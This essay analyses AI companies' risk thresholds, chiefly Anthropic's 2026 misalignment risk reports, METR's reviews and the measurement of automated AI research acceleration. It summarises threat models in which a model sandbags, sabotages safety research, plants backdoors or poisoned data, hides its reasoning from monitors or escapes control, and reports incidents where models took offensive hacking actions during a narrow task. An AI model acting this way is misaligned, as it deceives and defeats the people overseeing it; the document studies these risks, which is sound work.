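Anthropic has gone furthest in trying to estimate the risk itself. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk from the company's models of that summer at "very low, but not fully negligible". *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three general claims behind the assessment of Claude Opus 4:

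1. It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when told to.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one interaction to the next.

The first two claims are about ability, and such claims weaken as models improve. METR's pilot, with its two-day tasks, took place only a few months later. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

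On 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased and slightly more capable system that staff use heavily. The report considers eight routes to catastrophe, which a second LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, groups into pairs. A model could undermine safety research by holding back effort or by targeted sabotage. It could help future misaligned models through backdoors in code or poisoned training data. It could escape control, either outside the company or hidden within it. Or it could interfere with research at other AI companies or with decisions in major governments.

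The assessment breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into

R = p × h × u,

where p is the probability that this misalignment exists, h the harm it would be expected to cause and u the fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it shows up across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in particular ones. As the LessWrong post summarises them, Anthropic's ratings are:

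| Kind of misalignment | Probability (p) | Harm (h) | Fraction not prevented (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm combined | See previous column | Low |

Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It trained the new models much like earlier ones, in which it had found no such problem. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle. The company believes its alignment tests would provide many chances to detect a badly misaligned model. It is less confident in ruling out context-dependent misalignment, which would appear less often.

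The argument about safeguards is that a model would probably have to make several attempts to cause a catastrophe, and staff would need to catch only one. If monitoring had an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time. The argument is much weaker for theft of the model's weights, where a single success could be irreversible, so Anthropic argues that case separately.

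The assessment depends almost entirely on its first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If that claim is true, detecting no plots is good evidence that there are none. Otherwise it is weak evidence, and several of the low ratings lose their support at the same time.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of misalignment (p) and the share of harm that nothing prevents (u) are each 10% if the first claim is true and 50% if it is false. Their product is then 1% if the claim is true and 25% if it is false. If the claim has only a 5% chance of being false, the expected product is 2.2%, and more than half of that comes from the case in which the claim is false. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities first among the limitations of its assessment.

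The evidence for the claim comes largely from tests in which models did badly when they had to reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning or disguise their actions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the assessment, thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the tests.

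The commentary's sharpest objection is that Anthropic's argument assumes it would notice serious misbehaviour, yet it found the first three hacking incidents only when it went back through roughly 141,000 test transcripts. Thezvi attributes that review to events at OpenAI. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found nothing else as severe, which is reassuring about the past but doesn't show that Anthropic would catch the next incident promptly.

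Anthropic interprets the models' actions in the incidents as misaligned but within "a narrow scope", because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise. This fits the low rating for harm from known misalignment. Mistaking the real internet for a simulation does not seem to fully explain the models' actions. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as the two underlying problems.

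The eight routes fit that behaviour poorly. According to thezvi, the threat model concentrates on intentional damage and gives too little weight to harm that a model causes incidentally while pursuing another goal. A model with access to its successor's training code could do serious damage by cutting corners there, even if it had no plan to help future misaligned models. The objection is sound, because a list of deliberate plots cannot set an upper limit on the harm a model could cause by being careless about side effects.

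According to thezvi, the claims alone would support a rating of "very low" for the risks they cover, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The higher rating therefore reflects new evidence about how models behave and does not depend on an increase in their capabilities.

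METR reviewed the misalignment assessment two months later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document, so they could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but could not independently establish that the evidence was complete. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company without altering its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators.

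### Applying the four tests

Anthropic's threshold and Google's TCL both mention misalignment explicitly. OpenAI's main framework covers it only indirectly, through a cybersecurity threshold that could equally signal misuse.

Agreement among assessors is much harder to get. Opportunity is the easiest ingredient to check, because an auditor could go through a model's permissions to establish what it has access to. Ability is harder to check, because a model that is good at subterfuge may hide it, and propensity is harder still. The August assessment, as thezvi relays it, defines misalignment by what a reasonable person would object to if they fully understood a model's internal computations, perhaps through tools that don't yet exist. This definition is quite good, but it can't yet settle disputes because nobody can make the necessary observation.

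Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the chance that more capable AI systems will work against human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Two competent assessors could therefore look at the same scores and disagree about whether a company can "rule out" a loss of control.

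Crossing a threshold can coincide with a real change in risk when a company gives a model a great deal of new access at once. More often, access probably grows one permission at a time, so the crossing has no obvious date. Risk can also change without a crossing. A new training method might make a model more willing to harm bystanders without changing its abilities or access, and better alignment training could make a model safer even as it became more capable. The company raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" because of observed behaviour, which neither threshold measures directly.

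On the last test, the safeguards address the right danger. Monitoring, restricted access and alignment training all guard against misalignment, including inside the company, where the usual defences against misuse do little. But the companies' commitments to them vary. Google requires a risk assessment at its TCL and further safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. Anthropic's specific plan for its threshold is mainly to report on the risk, and OpenAI attaches no safeguards to its research categories.

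## How the thresholds for automated AI research are defined

All three companies have a threshold for automated AI research. It concerns how soon every other dangerous capability will arrive, whereas their thresholds for weapons or hacking concern what a model can do now.

Anthropic warns that faster AI research alone could make all the threats it lists, and others, "develop very quickly". Google says models that accelerate AI research could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks", whether the harm comes through misuse, misalignment or wider social effects. OpenAI originally included self-improvement in a category called Model Autonomy, but made it a separate category in 2025, citing the danger of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration".

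Suppose a company expects its models to reach a weapons threshold in two years and needs 18 months to build the safeguards. It has six months to spare. If the rate of progress doubles, the models reach the threshold after one year and the safeguards are six months late. AI might speed up the work on safeguards too, but probably not all of it, since some depends on slow laboratory trials.

Crossing this threshold could also make it harder to tell whether a model has crossed the others. Anthropic expects that by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, so developers would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated key evidence.

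Anthropic's threshold formally covers other fields, including energy, robotics and weapons development, where rapid progress could upset the balance of power. For now the company assesses only AI research, because it thinks current systems are strongest there and the ability is easier to measure. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined the February 2026 assessment, METR considers AI research a plausible early proxy for the other fields but asks for an explicit argument that AI research would become dangerous first.

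### What the definitions measure

The current definitions measure three different things: whether AI can replace research staff, how much it helps them, and how fast AI is progressing.

| What it measures | Threshold | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of staff | Anthropic, first route | Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost |
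| Replacement of staff | Google, automation level 1 | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |
| Replacement of staff | OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | The model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" |
| Help to staff | OpenAI, High | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
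| Rate of progress | Anthropic, second route | AI capabilities progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration |
| Rate of progress | Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress accelerate substantially from historical rates |
| Rate of progress | OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | The model causes a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months |

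Either route is enough for Anthropic's threshold, and either indicator is enough for OpenAI's Critical level.

The ability to replace staff depends mostly on the model, while the rate of progress depends on the whole company, including its computers and ways of working. Google's security recommendations reflect this difference. At the acceleration level, Google recommends security level 3 on RAND's scale, because it expects the speed-up to come from models integrated into workflows, which makes stolen weights less useful on their own. It recommends the stricter level 4 for a model that can automate a team. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to develop far more powerful ones in a short time.

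### Replacing researchers and helping them

The cost limits matter because a model might be able to do the work long before it can do it cheaply. If a company's research staff cost $200 million a year, models that did all their work for $1 billion would meet Anthropic's definition but not Google's, which calls for approximately comparable costs. OpenAI sets no cost limit and doesn't specify how much better than human researchers a "superhuman" agent would have to be.

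Google's phrase "any team" is slightly ambiguous. It most naturally means that the model could automate whichever team one chose, which would make the definition nearly as broad as Anthropic's. It could also mean that automating a single team is enough, in which case a model could reach the level much earlier.

A test of whether AI can replace researchers can miss a large acceleration in research. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's assessment, but objected to the reasoning. AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans still chose the direction of research.

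If a project took 100 hours of staff time and AI did 95 of them, the same staff could handle up to 20 times as many projects, given enough computing power. The AI would not have replaced the staff, but the second route in Anthropic's current definition could cover this case.

Even the narrower question of whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher was hard to answer. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, five of whom did not at first choose the lowest-risk answer. After follow-up conversations, 15 put the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months below 50%, and one never answered directly. METR pointed out that "below 50%" was the lowest option, so the answers could not show that the chance was small. Based on its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on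 their own work.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that this judgment required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

OpenAI's High level is meant as an early milestone and does not depend on whether AI can replace researchers. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it would need at Critical. High capability in this category requires stronger security controls, but no specific safeguards against misuse or misalignment. The definition is hard to apply because an assistant could save one researcher days of coding but be of little use to another who is waiting for an experiment to finish.

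### The arithmetic of a doubled rate

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year. Its example measures progress by the "effective scale-up", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a company uses three times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, and its algorithms are three times as efficient, the effective scale-up is

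3 × 3 = 9.

Each year multiplies what came before, so two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81. If the rate of progress is *r* times the baseline, the scale-up in one year is

*S* = 9^*r*.

The baseline scale-up is 9-fold a year. At 1.5 times the baseline rate, it is 27-fold, and at twice the rate, it is 81-fold, which is Anthropic's figure. Doubling the rate squares the yearly scale-up instead of doubling it, so an 18-fold year is only about 1.3 times as fast as the baseline.

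OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's threshold if OpenAI relies on the lagging indicator. OpenAI gives the example of moving from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At Anthropic's doubled rate, it would take ten weeks. If the two companies had the same baseline, a tripling of the rate of progress would satisfy Anthropic's rate condition but not OpenAI's.

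The companies use different baselines to measure acceleration. OpenAI compares progress with 2024. Anthropic uses both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Google refers to "historical rates" without naming a period and gives no number for what counts as a substantial acceleration.

The companies also require different evidence that AI caused the speed-up. Anthropic needs to find only that AI plausibly caused it, rather than extra staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Google and OpenAI define their levels by an acceleration that the model actually causes, so a company unsure of the cause could reach Anthropic's threshold before the other two.

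Google may use its own research progress, alongside formal tests, as evidence of how well a model can automate AI research. Outsiders might put more effort into drawing out a model's weapons or hacking abilities than the company's testers did. But Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its everyday work is already a demanding test. Outsiders cannot easily see the results, though.

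### Why doubling researchers' output is not enough

Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubled productivity could speed up progress by much less than a factor of two.

Research is only one source of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power still grows threefold a year, whatever the researchers do. To reach an 81-fold scale-up in a year, they would have to make algorithms 27 times as efficient instead of three times. That would be three years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), which is at the upper end of Cotra's estimate that algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

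Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(*L* × *C*),

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *C* the computing power available for experiments. If *C* stays the same, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Combined with Anthropic's example, the model gives these results:

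| Research labour | Speed of algorithmic progress | Effective scale-up in a year | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 9-fold | 1× |
| 2× | 1.4× | 14-fold | 1.2× |
| 4× | 2× | 27-fold | 1.5× |
| 9× | 3× | 81-fold | 2× |

Doubling the researchers' output therefore speeds up overall progress by only about 20%.

The exact figures depend on a rough assumption about how much a shortage of computing power for experiments limits progress. If researchers were never short of it, tripling their output would double the overall rate of progress. If experiments were a more serious bottleneck than in the model, even nine times the output might be too little.

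Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new speed. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take roughly four to nine times as much labour at first and perhaps ten times after several months, though she stresses that these figures are uncertain. She compares the tenfold case to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten ordinary colleagues would contribute less because they would have to coordinate their work.

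OpenAI's High level probably comes well before Anthropic's threshold for the same reason. Even if an assistant doubled every researcher's output, which may overstate its effect, progress would be only 1.2 times as fast under the model above.

### The rewordings of April and July 2026

Anthropic has had a threshold for AI research since October 2024. In March 2025 it divided the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating effective scaling. When it rewrote its framework in February 2026, it replaced both with a single criterion, which a model meets if it can "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year".

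Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of AI. In the simple model above, doubling progress requires nine times as much research labour, while doubling productivity is equivalent to having twice as much. Anthropic also added the route based on replacing its staff and changed the baseline from 2018–2024 to the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI.

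The new baseline created another problem, because progress can be twice as fast as it would be without AI and still be no faster than before. Suppose AI once progressed at a rate of 1, which here means a 9-fold scale-up each year. Then chips become scarce and new ideas harder to find, so the rate without AI's help would fall to 0.5, or a 3-fold scale-up each year. AI doubles that rate, which brings it back to 1.

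Under the April wording, this could count as a doubled rate. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not, and changed the definition to also require double the fastest past rate. That past rate must be measured over at least three generations of models, so one unusually large jump can't set the standard.

If *o* is the observed rate, *n* the rate expected without AI and *b* the fastest past rate, the April condition was

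*o* ≥ 2*n*,

and the July version adds

*o* ≥ 2*b*.

With *b* set at 1, and assuming that the definition's other conditions hold, the two versions give these results:

| Rate without AI (*n*) | Effect of AI | Observed rate (*o*) | April version | July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles it | 2 | Met | Met |
| 0.5 | Doubles it | 1 | Met | Not met |
| 0.5 | Quadruples it | 2 | Met | Met |
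| 1.5 | Multiplies it by 1.5 | 2.25 | Not met | Not met |

Anthropic's reason for the change is that if progress is steady or slowing, there may be a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than accelerate. Slowdowns from other causes could keep offsetting the growing help from AI. The change fits the threshold's purpose fairly well, because in that case other dangerous capabilities would arrive no sooner than before.

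But the July version gives less warning if the slowdown is temporary. Suppose a chip shortage caused the slowdown and then ended. Progress without AI would return to 1, and if AI still doubled it, the observed rate would jump to 2. The company would have depended on AI for half its progress throughout the shortage without meeting this part of the definition.

In the last row of the table, progress is more than twice as fast as ever before, so society has much less time to prepare, but AI contributes too little to meet either version of the threshold. Google's acceleration level might apply, because its definition does not require AI to account for a doubling of the pace.

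Both revisions mostly made the rate criterion harder to meet. The April revision ruled out the easier interpretation, and the July revision added a second comparison. The July version also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could". Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications and explained the July change publicly. Both revisions fit the stated aim.

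The company that would face the consequences of crossing the threshold also chose its wording. Under Anthropic's policy, if a model passes this threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, the company promises to delay development until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The revision took effect on 8 July. In its second review (2026), which examined Anthropic's August assessment of automated research, METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

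Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It wants to identify the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. A doubled rate of progress could be a sign of this, but could also come from a one-time gain that soon levels off. To tell the two apart, Anthropic has to predict whether progress will keep accelerating. It also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

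More data doesn't always resolve the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public information, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were still significantly uncertain. Other outsiders have even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors.

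OpenAI's lagging indicator requires less prediction, because the company can compare the dates of its new models with those of its 2024 models. But if OpenAI waited three months for that evidence while moving at five times the 2024 pace, it would make as much progress as in 15 months at the old rate. Anthropic can act sooner because its definition covers a doubling that it "observes or expects", but if it acts on an expected doubling, the date of the crossing depends on its own forecast.

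## Anthropic's finding in November 2026 that its research threshold was met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported in an amended prospectus for its planned share offering that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The company relied on the part of the definition that covers a doubling it expects. In February, Anthropic had still rated the risk from automated research as very low.

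### Nine months of revisions

METR accepted the February rating, which applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on that evidence alone. But its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so in any key field.

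METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and recommended a larger survey and more evidence that would give early warning. Much of the existing evidence was confidential, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged AI to have significantly sped up its research, but not yet to have doubled its speed.

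The confidential version of the August report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the report implied 1.97. The public version's "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but readers could easily have imagined something like 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

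METR thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold, but it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's public position then changed within about two weeks. The last four rows follow Zinner's comparison of the documents:

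| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk Report | The risk is very low |
| 14 August | Risk Report | AI has sped up research, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Prospectus | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but has not designated any current model as past it |
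| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

On 2 November, Anthropic also admitted that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. Eight days later, it removed its statement that it had not designated any current model.

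Anthropic's earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, but a prospectus changes the incentives. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers will usually prefer to disclose even risks that might not materialise. Fast progress is also a selling point. 杨 (2026) observes in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report in the Chinese trade press, that the disclosures helped Anthropic emphasise its technical advantage. The announcement is therefore less clearly an admission against Anthropic's interests than it might have been in a Risk Report.

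### How the company could cross before its newest model

The system card and the prospectus can both be right because Anthropic assessed different things in them. In the card, it assessed one model, Mythos 5.2, and found that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers. In the prospectus, it assessed how fast its models were improving, an assessment that has to cover several models, including some that don't exist yet.

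Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", in the words of the filing that Zinner quotes, rather than on what it had observed from current models. For example, a company whose recent models improved at 1.8 times the old rate could expect the rate to double if early results from its next models suggested 2.3 times, even though it had not yet released a model that showed a doubling.

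This lets the company act before benchmark scores confirm the trend. But Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them. If the next models are disappointing, Anthropic will have declared the threshold met too early, and outsiders currently cannot judge how likely that is.

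Forecasts of this kind have recently been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

### How METR measured the rate

Five days before the determination, METR published the most detailed outside evidence on Anthropic's pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. According to Brinsa, the evaluators did not try the unreleased models themselves.

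The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of its members shared this view.

The part of the case that outsiders can follow uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on LessWrong that replots the data, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. METR's ratio of 1.9 then implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year:

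29 / 15 ≈ 1.9.

Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Such comparisons depend on the scale used. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also used the length of tasks that models can complete, but took the logarithm first. Without the logarithm, a length that doubled every six months would look like an acceleration even though its growth rate never changed.

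For each model, an important date was the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This allowed METR to include models that the public had never seen. Mowshowitz reports that the newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

They also help with the harder problem of telling a lasting change in speed from a single jump. Suppose one company gains 29 points in a year because its rate of progress has doubled, and another gains 29 because one unusually good model added 14 points to an ordinary year's 15. The two look the same after one year, but in the second year the first company gains 29 points again and the other gains only 15.

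Anthropic's scores rose sharply with its first Mythos models, so a single jump was a reasonable explanation while only public models were available. The newer internal models continued the steep trend, which counts against a single jump. It remains possible that there was both a jump and a lasting increase in the rate. dprkay's version of this, with a jump at Mythos and a lasting increase to 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well.

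The 95% confidence interval around METR's 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. Putting easy and hard tasks on one scale requires an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. If the gaps between the hardest tasks count for more points, the newest models seem to be improving faster. Under other assumptions, METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The problem gets worse as models approach full marks on the benchmarks, because fewer tasks remain to distinguish them.

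The starting point could also bias the result, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025. If its normal pace was 20 points a year, then 29 points is an acceleration of only 1.45 times. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that either the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

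METR's overall estimate also drew on confidential measures of progress, including estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

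The argument has some merit, since publishing how to speed up research could bring on the acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn about. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgment. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one of its team members, who declined, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full version.

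### How much of the acceleration came from AI

The threshold requires that automated research plausibly caused a large part of the doubling. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

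Anthropic's employees disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Staff gave much higher estimates of AI's effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Neither figure contradicts a doubling of progress, since experiments still need computing power and much of the extra code may not matter. Cotra notes that the polls are surprisingly close to her own estimate that labour must have sped up about tenfold. METR considered the polls, in which people voted with emoji, very loose evidence.

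The economist's objection is that researchers are not the only thing that could have increased. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but argues that Anthropic would then have had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. A company whose staff can suddenly test ten ideas a day will want enough machines to run the tests. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

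*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour and *C* the computing power for research. If *C* stays the same, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 5.3 times as much labour. If both inputs grow together, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. A smaller contribution from AI could therefore explain the same acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because experiments use computing power too. METR's planned check on how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety might have helped, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through. Tadepalli's calculation depends on how one assigns credit. If Anthropic bought the extra machines only because AI had made them worth buying, one could reasonably say that AI caused that part of the acceleration too.

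A second rival explanation is that Anthropic may have gotten the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in steps before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025.

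This fits METR's view that other factors mattered at the start. In August, Anthropic was also fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, though it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. But OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, apparently without much help from AI, so Anthropic's sustained speed is weak evidence that AI is responsible. METR thinks it has better reasons for its 80% figure, but Anthropic redacted them.

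### Do the figures add up to the threshold?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She reads the definition as requiring that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly explain the increase. On that reading, an acceleration of about twofold, with 80% of it due to AI, is close enough to meet the threshold.

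The definition also compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and this makes the result less clear. Set the earlier rate at 1 and the current rate at 1.9, so that the acceleration is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of it, the rate without AI would be 1.18, because the other causes would still have added 0.18. The results for different shares are:

| AI's share of the acceleration | Rate without AI | Current rate compared with rate without AI |
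|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 times |

With AI's share at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to be double the rate without AI. That is within the range METR considers possible but well above its central estimate. The comparison with Anthropic's fastest past rate could also be harder to satisfy, because METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, not the fastest part of it. However, AI was already helping somewhat during that period. Without that help, the earlier rate would have been lower and the present acceleration would look larger.

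The published evidence therefore can't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October. This may be why Anthropic relied on its expectations, since it then only had to show that a doubling was coming.

The definition also requires that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the necessary feedback loop into three steps. Better models must provide more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort, and that effort must produce better models.

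Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain. A doubling of speed without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still arise later. Progress might also depend on algorithms that only work at a larger scale, in which case faster researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs. His evidence on the third step is a problem for anyone who doubts AI's contribution, because if progress sped up without much extra labour, AI must have become easier to improve, which would also strengthen the loop.

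METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating the compounding would imply superintelligence within a year. Davidson considers the evidence a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect explosive acceleration afterwards.

### Why the models failed Epoch AI's test

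A month before METR's assessment, Epoch AI published results that seem to conflict with it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen, and the models fell far short.

Both findings can be sound because Epoch AI tested models working alone, while METR measured a company in which people and models work together. For example, a researcher might have ten ideas, one of them good. If each idea takes two days to implement, she may try three and miss the good one. If a model can implement each in an hour, she can try all ten by the end of the next day. The company then gets the improvement much sooner, although the same model might never have thought of the idea.

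METR's own findings fit this explanation. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. However, researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

The two studies therefore concern different ways of meeting the threshold. Epoch AI's result is evidence that models cannot yet replace a research staff, which agrees with what Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5.2. METR's result is evidence about the rate of progress, which can double while people still supply the best ideas.

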